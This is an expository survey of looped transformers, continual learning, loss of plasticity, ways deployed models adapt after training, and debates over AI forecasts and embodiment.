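Anthropic's study of Claude found something like a global workspace in a network without loops, and left open whether repeated layers would produce the same thing. In September 2026, Wang and Reid tested this in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They applied the Jacobian lens, the tool from the Claude study, to Ouro, to Huginn with 16 loops, and to an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. All three had a workspace whose contents the researchers could read and change, but the two looped models maintained it differently.

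One prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Ouro represented Italy in both its second and third loops, but the lens could not follow the idea from one loop to the next. Wang and Reid think that each loop converts its conclusions into a form close to output tokens, because training required a prediction after every loop, and that the next loop then rebuilds the workspace. To change an idea, they had to keep intervening in all the remaining loops.

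Huginn carried ideas through all 16 loops, but interventions worked only within about two loops of the one being read with the lens. Wang and Reid found that Huginn preserved an idea by repeatedly recomputing it from the input, which every loop receives again. This differs from the self-sustaining activity that Dehaene and Naccache consider important in the brain. Huginn could put into words 98% of the ideas it computed itself, but none of the 97 that the researchers inserted. The two looped models also differ in size, data and training, so the study cannot show which differences in their behavior the loops caused. It does show that a model with repeated layers can have a workspace, while the ordinary transformer shows that a workspace does not require them.

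### A new ability or a different cost

So far, repeating layers has mainly changed how much memory and computation language models need. Models with repeated layers need fewer weights, much as loops in the brain save neurons, but they usually need more computation than an ordinary model of equal quality. Loopie shows that good engineering can turn the memory savings into time savings.

Repeating layers could give a transformer a new ability if the number of loops grew with the length of the problem. With the depth given by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, a looped transformer could follow the five cups through any number of swaps in a single pass without new weights, which an ordinary transformer probably cannot do. But trained models have not yet shown such open-ended gains. Prairie and colleagues found that adding loops when running a trained model helped less and less until the improvement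 stopped, and Schwethelm and colleagues consider it an open question whether extra loops help reliably.

The modified DeltaNet is a stronger candidate for a new ability, because it can track the cups through any number of swaps with a fixed set of layers. A transformer can do this too, but more slowly, by writing down the order after each swap. The advantage of these models is therefore that they can do more in a single pass. None of the experiments has found a task that a model with internal loops can learn but an ordinary transformer that can write out intermediate steps cannot.

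## The case that a general intelligence must keep learning

Someone who starts a new job learns colleagues' names, the quirks of the software and eventually the work itself, without forgetting how to drive. A feedback loop can hold an intermediate result during a calculation, but people need to remember what they learn at work for months or years.

Continual learning means gaining new facts and skills during use while keeping the old ones and staying able to learn more. These abilities can fail separately. A network may master every new task but forget the previous one, or it may keep what it knows but slowly become unable to learn anything else. Most deployed language models avoid both problems because their weights stay fixed, although they can adapt to what they have just read and consult files of notes.

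### Swallows and penguins

A single neuron is enough to show why networks forget. Suppose it scores how well a bird flies, from 0 to 4. One input is 1 if the bird has feathers, the other is 1 if it has long wings, and the score is the weighted sum of the two. A swallow has both features and should score 4. A penguin has only feathers and should score 0. Training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps:

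| Training so far | Feathers weight | Long-wings weight | Swallow's score | Penguin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swallows only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Then penguins only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both, mixed together | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Training on swallows raises both weights equally. Training on penguins then lowers the feathers weight to 0, which halves the swallow's score. A feathers weight of 0 and a long-wings weight of 4 would work for both birds, but training on penguins alone cannot produce those weights, because a penguin's long-wings input is 0 and so the long-wings weight never changes.

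Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In a large network, each weight contributes to many abilities, so new training can damage old ones that seem unrelated. Mixing old examples with new ones prevents this, but it is expensive. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

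### Fast and slow storage in the brain

Brains learn mainly by strengthening and weakening synapses, so they face the same conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals solve it with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, can record an event after a single exposure. It uses a small, largely separate group of neurons for each event, so memories interfere little with one another. The cortex changes slowly, and its overlapping connections capture what many events have in common.

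According to the theory, the hippocampus later reactivates its recent memories, especially during sleep, and the cortex learns from them a little at a time, mixed with older material. Neuroscientists call this gradual transfer consolidation. Recordings from rats fit the theory, since hippocampal cells that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps.

In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), the neuroscientist Takaki Komiyama says this balance between learning new things and keeping old ones is what makes the brain special. A machine that learned continually would need the same balance but could achieve it differently, because a computer can store old examples exactly and replay them at any time, which a brain cannot do.

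### Losing the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues studied a less familiar problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning anything new. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into half a million small tasks, each to tell two categories apart, such as stop signs and school buses. They trained a network on 1,200 images from one pair, going through them 250 times, then tested it on 200 new images and moved on to the next pair. They never retested it on old pairs, so forgetting could not lower its score. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline had to come from the network.

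On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values, and some did worse. The decline appeared across many designs and settings, and popular training methods such as the Adam optimiser made it worse.

A second experiment used an 18-layer network that had to recognise 5 categories of image, then 10, and so on up to 100, while still practising the old ones. At first, its earlier learning helped it beat a fresh network trained on the same images. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The most severe failure involved a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though nothing in its world had changed. After 20 million steps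 it failed on every attempt.

Many neurons in the networks had become dormant, and others had become near copies of each other. A neuron that outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative becomes dormant if that sum is negative for every input. Small changes to its weights then leave its output at zero, so they don't show which way to adjust the weights during training.

The remedy, continual backpropagation, trains a network in the usual way but occasionally gives a little-used neuron a fresh start. It keeps a running estimate u of each neuron's usefulness:

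u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|,

where h is the neuron's activation and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A neuron with activation 2 and outgoing weights 0.5 and −1 contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 at that step. The method gives the least useful neuron new random input weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement cannot disturb what the network already does. Newcomers get a period of protection. In the 512-neuron final layer of the 18-layer network, the method replaced about one neuron every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity there, and the ant kept improving when the researchers combined the method with a mild penalty on large weights.

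Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity needs a random ingredient in addition to gradient descent, the usual method of reducing error in small steps, but their own results are more mixed. On the ImageNet pairs, a penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, let a network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The 18-layer network had such a penalty and still declined, so the penalty does not work in every case. The networks were also small by current standards. In one of the simpler tests, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The team lacked the resources to study large language models systematically.

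Researchers are still working out the cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites rival explanations based on dormant neurons, on the curvature of the error (how sharply it bends as the weights change) and on a collapse in the variety of directions in which a network can learn. Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), reports Richard Sutton's view that a related problem, catastrophic forgetting, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Sutton co-authored the 2024 study and is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The 2024 experiments don't establish his claim, because one never tested old tasks and another kept supplying the old examples.

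### The big world hypothesis

Difficulties in building a continual learner do not show that anyone needs one. Javed, a former student of Sutton's, has argued with him that every capable agent does, because the world is too big to learn in advance. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". The argument built on it goes roughly as follows:

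1. No agent or simulator can hold a complete model of the world.
2. Bigger computers will not change this, because the world becomes more complex along with them.
3. An agent therefore has to rely on an approximation.
4. Which approximation serves it best depends on its current situation, and situations change.
5. So an agent that stops updating its approximation will do worse than it could.

The first premise is hard to deny. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an agent is part of its world, so a fully detailed model of that world would have to contain the whole agent, including the model itself. In support of the second premise, Javed and Sutton note that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. The world also includes other people and machines, which change in response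 to what the agent does.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Suppose an agent can store only one number and has to predict delivery times, which are 10 minutes in one district and 2 in another. It alternates between the districts, making ten deliveries in each before switching. The best fixed prediction is 6, which is wrong by 4 minutes every time, a squared error of 16. If the agent instead moves its prediction halfway towards each new result, its errors after a change of district are about 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and its average squared error is about 8.5, much better than the fixed prediction. But if the district changes after every delivery, each update moves the prediction towards the wrong time for the next delivery, and the squared error settles at about 28. An agent that could store two numbers and recognise the districts would be right every time without updating anything.

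Continual learning is useful when an agent has limited capacity and its circumstances last long enough to be worth learning. People are often in that position. A doctor who moves to a new hospital needs to learn its layout, but has no use for the layout of every hospital in the world.

In this example, the agent updates its prediction h by the rule h ← ½h + ½y, where y is the latest delivery time. The rule never changes, so a recurrent network with fixed weights could apply it and keep h in its activity. The big world argument therefore gives an agent a reason to update something, but not necessarily its weights.

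In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to make the argument exact. They treat the agent as a small part of a larger computation, such as a patch of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to their neighbours and which can imitate any computer. However large the agent grows, its world is larger, and in this setting an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal. But the agent's goal is interactivity, roughly the ability to keep producing behaviour that is complex yet predictable from its past. The experiments measure interactivity by how much an agent that continues learning reduces its prediction error compared with one that has stopped, so an agent that stops can gain nothing on that measure. The paper shows that one can define a world where learning never loses its value, but it does not establish whether ordinary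 goals, such as curing a patient or designing a bridge, have the same property.

The size of the world is also distinct from its rate of change. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes an environment in which the lowest error an agent of capacity c can reach is 1/c, so doubling its capacity always halves that minimum. But if this environment never changed, an agent of fixed size could learn the best approximation it had room for and then stop learning.

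*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they get larger. If they do, a large enough model might need little correction about how the world works in general, but it would still have to learn particular facts, such as where someone left their keys this morning.

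### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton give a different reason to keep learning. They argue that human data contains only what people already know, and that developers have used up most of the best of it. Any fixed method of generating more data will fall behind as the learner improves, so the data has to improve too. It can if it comes from the learner's own experience, meaning its actions and their results.

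Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more through trial and error with a proof checker. They also want rewards to come from results, because experts cannot reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's resting heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

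This is a good argument for trial and error, and the AI proofs of 2026 fit the prediction that systems would go beyond what people had written. But the trial and error can happen before release. AlphaZero, another of their examples, discovered new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself, then played its opponents with fixed weights.

Silver and Sutton's second argument does concern systems in use. People and animals live in one continuous stream of experience, whereas a language model typically carries little from one conversation to the next. A tutor that works with a student for a year needs to keep track of which explanations failed months earlier. Silver and Sutton again leave the method open, defining reinforcement learning so that adaptation "may happen by any means", including a response to recent input that does not change the weights.

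Sutton was blunter in the Sequoia interview, released in August 2026. "All learning is continual," he said. "It's not a special phase." He considers this the ordinary position and thinks a field that needs a separate term for continual learning has become "weird". He estimated that language makes up about a quarter of intelligence. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix … is 'a big mistake'* (2026) also quotes him objecting to training on artificial data because the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is "microscopic". Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build an alternative, and they aim to have a trillion-parameter mind within five to ten years that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

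Sutton presented part of the plan in *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. In this design, every component learns continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. In principle, weights that hold settled knowledge could then change slowly while others adapt fast, a little like the slow-learning cortex and the fast-learning hippocampus.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, agrees that current models lack continual learning but doubts that they are a dead end. He thinks imitating people can give a system a useful starting point for learning from experience, and that some future way of adjusting a model's weights during use might reproduce continual learning. If he is right, lifelong learning could be added to language models without replacing them.

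### The patient H.M.

The case of Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., is the closest thing to a human test of whether general intelligence requires continued learning. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and some surrounding tissue on both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, H.M. could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes of being distracted. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. His score on a standard memory scale was 67, where the average is 100.

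If general intelligence means solving unfamiliar problems over a few minutes, H.M. kept it while losing nearly all ability to form new conscious memories. This is strong evidence that reasoning does not stop as soon as this kind of learning does. However, intelligence tests of the time consisted mostly of short questions and relied on vocabulary and knowledge he had built up over 27 years. Nobody tested whether he could master a new profession, and he needed other people's care for the rest of his life.

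H.M. could still learn some things. Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of doing it before. He also picked up a few facts after the operation, and could later draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into. His synapses were still changing, so he was not equivalent to a network with frozen weights.

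His older memories survived much better than those from the years just before surgery, as one would expect if the cortex had already taken them over. But his case tells us little about how intelligence develops without the hippocampus, since his had worked normally throughout his childhood. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They could not reliably remember the events of a day, yet they attended ordinary schools and acquired language and factual knowledge in the low-average to average range. Part of each hippocampus remained, so they may have kept some capacity for fast learning. Still, their cases suggest that a person can become intelligent with a badly impaired memory for events, as long as slower learning continues.

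### A system that already knew enough

Neither H.M. nor these young people show what would happen to a mind that learned nothing at all, but software comes closer. Developers can copy a trained network's weights in minutes, and the copy has all the abilities of the original. Those abilities came from learning, but the copy went through no training itself, so a system does not need a history of learning to have them.

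Whether a system needs to keep learning depends on the task. Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so a program that looks up the answers has nothing left to learn about them. But most human work depends on information that can't be learned in advance, such as tomorrow's test results or the preferences of a customer who has not yet called. A system that couldn't take in new information would fail at such tasks, and it would not be generally intelligent under any definition that includes the ability to learn.

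That requirement holds in principle, but it is modest. A system with fixed weights could meet it by holding new information in its activity or in written notes. New skills are a harder test of this approach than new facts. An accountant who had to reread the tax code before every question might answer correctly, but slowly, and the reading would grow with every rule and client. An accountant with practice no longer needs to look most of it up. The case for changing the weights therefore rests largely on the time and processing it would save, and on whether notes can ever convey the kind of skill that H.M. gained from practice and could not have described.

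## How current AI systems adapt after training

An AI system can take in new information after training in four main ways. Developers can put the information in the model's input, save it in files the model can read, retrain the model from time to time, or let its weights change during use. Only the last resembles the constant adjustment of synapses in a brain, and few deployed models use it.

### Learning from the input

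In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from what it has just read, without any change to its weights. It relies on attention, whose weighted mix of earlier content can be written as

Σ a(i) · v(i),

where v(i) is the content at position i and a(i) is its share. Better matches get larger shares, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the input lists past deliveries that took 10 minutes in the north of a city and 2 in the south, and the next delivery is in the north. If the northern entries get 90% of the attention, the result is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 minutes. An agent that keeps adjusting one stored number does badly when the district changes after every delivery. Attention copes because it keeps every entry and looks up the relevant ones.

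The method can be used for much more than looking up numbers. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

A language model can use information it is given during a conversation, but the next conversation starts without it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, compares language models to people who can no longer form long-term memories. Such a model has its immediate input and what it learned before training ended, but nothing from the time between. The comparison is imperfect. The amnesic patient H.M. could still improve a skill through practice, which a network with fixed weights could not do without outside help. He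 could not, however, consult an entire book word for word, as a model can.

### A working year in tokens

A long enough input might make the other methods unnecessary. Suppose an office worker reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute and spends three hours in conversation at 150 words a minute. That is 30,000 words of reading and 27,000 of conversation, or 57,000 words a day. At four tokens for every three words, the total is 76,000 tokens a day, or about 17.5 million in a year of 230 working days.

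| Maximum input in tokens | Working days it can hold |
|---|---|
| 128,000 | 1.7 |
| 256,000 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 |
| 17,500,000 | 230 |

Several commercial models accept about a million tokens, which is less than three weeks of work for a worker who handles an estimated 17.4 million tokens a year. The daily hours behind this estimate are guesses, but halving them would still give 8.7 million tokens a year. The estimate also excludes everything the worker sees or does by hand.

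Longer inputs take more memory because the model stores activations for every token. In Llama 3.1 405B, each of 126 layers keeps two vectors of 1,024 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte in total at two bytes per number. A working year of input would fill 9 terabytes, eleven times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs store less, but with full attention the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

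People don't remember a year of work word for word. A record of that year that kept one token in twenty would fit into a million tokens, but a person or the model would have to know in advance which tokens to keep.

### Notes and retrieved files

Saved files remove the limit on storage. A typical retrieval system cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector. It then turns the user's question into a vector, finds the passages with the most similar vectors, and adds their text to the input. A model can also write its own notes and read them at the start of the next session. Files preserve exact wording for as long as anyone wants, and people can inspect and correct them.

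Retrieval fails when the useful passage does not resemble the question. A search for picnic menus may miss a note about a client's nut allergy. Notes also leave things out. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code shortens a long session to a summary. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel reports that the tool often then reversed improvements that he and the tool had worked hard on, because the summary did not include the reasons for them.

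A better summary would have fixed that problem. Patel's deeper objection is that some skills cannot be taught through notes at all. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He argues that nobody will learn to play this way, however good the instructions become.

### Periodic retraining

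Retraining can add a skill to a model's weights. Developers collect new data, mix in old data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, train the model on both, and release the updated version. One training run gives the skill to every copy of the model, whereas each person has to learn it separately.

In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that supplies practice environments for training AI models. Its companies hire experts to build them. One example is a simulated company takeover with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI laboratories buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them by trial and error.

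A retrained model cannot easily acquire knowledge that matters to only one user. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a chatbot retrained every hour would be the same for everyone at any given moment, while each person's brain learns from that person's own life. A laboratory could train a separate version for each customer, but it would need enough examples and a way to score the results. Retraining also delays the use of new information, whereas a person who learns that a supplier has gone bankrupt can act on it at once.

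*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* poses a dilemma about this kind of training. It argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them every piece of office software beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not close. The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that models trained in advance to do AI research could help invent systems that learn on the job.

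### Training on the text being read

Tandon and colleagues built a transformer that keeps training while it reads. In the simplest version of their method, TTT-E2E, the ordinary training rule updates the model's weights after every token of a user's document to reduce the error on that token. If the document mentions several times that a customer wants parcels left at the side door, the updates make those words more likely in similar sentences later, even when attention no longer reaches the earlier mentions.

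Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they stand, and such weights may respond poorly to further updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore also train the starting weights, W(0). For each training text, the program makes the updates it would make in use and averages the errors along the way:

L(W(0)) = (1/T) · Σ ℓ(t), with each ℓ(t) calculated at W(t−1).

The program then changes W(0) to reduce this average. Every later set of weights depends on W(0) through the updates in between, so the program has to calculate how changing W(0) would alter those updates. In a small test on a network without attention, the updates helped only slightly when the starting weights had been trained in the ordinary way, but when the starting weights had been trained for such updates, the network did almost as well as one with full attention.

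The full-scale version updates the weights once every 1,000 tokens, since single-token updates are slow and unstable. Attention covers the last 8,000 tokens, so the model can still use text that the weights have not yet been updated on. Updates change only the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers, and each of those layers has a second, frozen feed-forward block to protect older knowledge.

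The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than an otherwise similar transformer with full attention, and kept the same lead as the texts got longer. Two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E also processed text 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because the computation it needs per token does not grow with the length of the text.

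Some of that lead doesn't come from memory, because TTT-E2E was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights need to suit only the beginning of a text, which is an easier task. A test with a smaller, 24-layer model is better evidence that the updates store something useful. The model kept pace with full attention on longer texts when the program updated 6 or 12 layers, but not when it updated only 1 or 3.

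What the weights store is not the exact wording. In another test, the models had to find a number hidden in a long, unrelated text. The table gives the percentage they found:

| Length of text in tokens | Full attention | Attention to the last 8,000 tokens only | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| 128,000 | 86 | 5 | 5 |

An 8,000-token window covers a quarter of the middle-length text and a sixteenth of the longest. TTT-E2E found the number about as often as it fell within the window, so the weight updates did not help it find the number. Tandon and colleagues expected this weakness and compare their method to a student who forgets a lecturer's first word but keeps the intuition. An employee needs both intuition and exact details, such as account numbers, and a file can supply the details.

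Training is also slow, taking 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training. The model starts every new text from W(0), though a program could instead save the updated weights for each user. In the version with 760 million weights, this would take 176 megabytes per user, because 88 million weights change and each takes two bytes. But the longest test covered less than two days of the office worker's year, and it is unclear how well the model would work after months of updates to the same weights.

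### Blocks that learn at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues try to make what a model learns last longer. In their view, an ordinary transformer has only two speeds of learning. Attention takes in every token, while the blocks of neurons that hold its knowledge never change after training. Their continuum memory system replaces each block with a chain of blocks, and updates a block with weights θ only after every C tokens:

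θ ← θ − Σ η · ∂ℓ/∂θ, summed over the last C tokens.

Suppose three blocks update every 1,000, 20,000 and 400,000 tokens. If the model processes 76,000 tokens a day, the first block updates 76 times a day, the second about four times a day, and the third about every five days. If the fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it. In some versions, the slower learning also sets the starting weights of the faster blocks, so knowledge they have lost can be recovered.

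This preserves recurring patterns better than single events. A fact that appears once in 400,000 tokens contributes very little to the slow block's weekly update, and the fast block may have lost it by then. The brain appears to solve this problem by replaying recent memories during sleep. Behrouz and colleagues accept that this replay may matter even more than learning at the time of an event, but their design covers only learning at the time of the event.

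The complete model, Hope, adds a fast memory that uses each token to set how strongly it learns from that token and how much old content it discards. In a test where categories arrived a few at a time, a version of the design sorted requests to digital assistants, questions from bank customers and encyclopedia entries more accurately than in-context learning and the other continual-learning methods in the comparison. Developers can also start the blocks from the weights of an existing model, so they could try the design without giving up their transformers.

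Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because the model loses what it learned once the text is gone. Whether a network changes its weights or only its activations therefore matters less than whether what it learned lasts. A network with fixed weights and a good set of notes retains what it learned, unlike one whose weights return to their starting values after every document.

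### Measured gains from practice

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested whether language models could improve over a series of problems by revising a file of notes as they worked. The models' weights stayed fixed, and nobody told them which answers were correct. In the Game of 24, where a player has to combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles without notes and 99% with them. It had written a short program for solving the puzzles, saved it and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition, but smaller models gained much less.

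In the Game of 24, notes conveyed a skill because the skill could be written as a program. The game is an extreme case, since one discovery solves nearly every puzzle. Few jobs have a single solution like that, and a program cannot store a saxophonist's breath control for the next student.

Other experiments changed a model's weights. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to rewrite a passage as study notes and then learn from those notes. When it later answered questions about the passage without seeing it, it got 47.0% right, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones declined.

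Tandon and colleagues cite AlphaProof as an example of practice on a single task. For each hard problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof generated easier versions and trained on them by trial and error, which worked because a proof checker could score every attempt. It reached silver-medal standard. Tandon and colleagues also mention a robot controller that kept learning from video of its workstation and improved much more when the researchers did not reset its weights.

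Together, these experiments show that both notes and weight changes can improve performance, at least on short, similar tasks or where a machine can check the results. They don't test conditions like those of an employee's first six months, when tasks vary, feedback is vague and the employee has to learn new skills without losing old ones.

### Patel's argument from office work

Patel's June 2025 essay is about the period after training. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays for his podcast. These tasks involve only text and should suit the models well, but he rated them five out of ten and still hired people. He argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they gather context, examine their failures and make small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence. A user who wants a model to get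 better at a task can only rewrite its instructions.

He predicted that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small company's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, but he expected their value to jump suddenly once someone found one, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

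One of his examples suggests a simpler remedy. He co-wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own. Its suggestions improved after about four paragraphs, but the improvement was gone in the next session. A program could save those paragraphs and reload them. That would be easy for one essay but much harder for six months of corrections, because nobody knows which of them will matter next.

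Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply that learning on the job is very useful, but thought Patel had overstated the difference between people and machines. He said people mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Current systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considered both differences of degree. He thought simple fine-tuning, meaning a little extra training, would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that the models of the time failed at programming mostly for other reasons. He estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and that AI developers would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many, for a single training run. Machines could therefore learn much less efficiently than people and still end up more capable.

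Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI systems would learn flexibly during use by the end of 2028. He expected AI programmers to speed up research so much that an invention otherwise due in 2032 would arrive years earlier. In the scenario, developers start with a clumsy version in which they train the model on recent work every week, and later every day.

In December 2025, Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that laboratories would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

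### A new forecast and an old complaint

Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking deep new questions. Patel replies that AI research depends less on such questions than mathematics does. A laboratory mainly needs to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and it can measure both. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic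 was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published on 24 November, Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, but "it can't be my video editor". He has changed his view of how this gap will close. He now expects automated research to produce in a single year as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to lead to systems that are general in the way people are.

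On this view, a system does not need to learn on the job to automate AI research, but may need to for much other work. The prediction depends on whether gains on measurable research tasks carry over to skills that are hard to score. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, argues that finding measures a system cannot game is most of the work. Patel answers that some measures suit any design, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He says people are still clearly better at this. He adds that a good learning method tends to work on other tasks too. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation and turned out to be good at generating images.

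Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between the two that Patel hosted in November, Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI researchers could keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and outside data. Kokotajlo puts the same chance above 50% and thinks weaknesses such as needing so many examples will disappear quickly once research speeds up.

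Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, by the end of 2027. Patel's complaint could still apply then, because a system might need far more practice than a person to win.

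## Arguments that intelligence needs a body or grounding

To learn to play, Patel's saxophone student needs lungs, fingers and an instrument that squeaks when the breath is wrong, as well as a good memory. Many researchers believe that intelligence in general needs something similar, but they mean different things by "body", and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

### Four meanings of embodiment

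*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan) defines embodiment as presence in physical space, which a robot has and a program lacks. Other papers require only a loop of sensing and acting, in which what a system does changes what it senses next. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) allows this loop to run through a virtual environment. *Position* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) goes further and counts a network router that learns from the traffic it directs as embodied.

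A body's shape can also help control its movement. Engineers have built two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without a motor, sensor or computer, because the length and weight of the legs make each step lead into the next. Paolo and colleagues cite robotics research in which matching the controls closely to the body's dynamics saved energy.

A living body also has needs, such as food and a stable temperature, that it must keep regulating. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call this internal embodiment. The four features can occur separately:

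| System | Physical body | Loop of sensing and acting | Shape does part of the work | Needs to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A motorless walking machine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A program that plays chess | No | Yes | No | No |
| A game character that must find food | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Grounding is a connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for, which is different from having a body. A walking machine can have a body but no symbols. A program that reads a distant thermometer over the internet cannot move anything, but the temperature it records depends on the real temperature. A body is one way to get grounding, and the dispute is partly about whether there are others.

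### The argument from meaning

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work it out, as codebreakers do, by relying on what they know about the world. Harnad thinks that someone with no first language never could. Critics of language models have built on this example:

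1. A symbol means something to a system only if it connects to what it stands for.
2. Text connects symbols only to other symbols.
3. So a system that learns from text alone does not understand it.
4. General intelligence requires understanding.
5. So general intelligence requires some other connection to the world, such as senses and a body.

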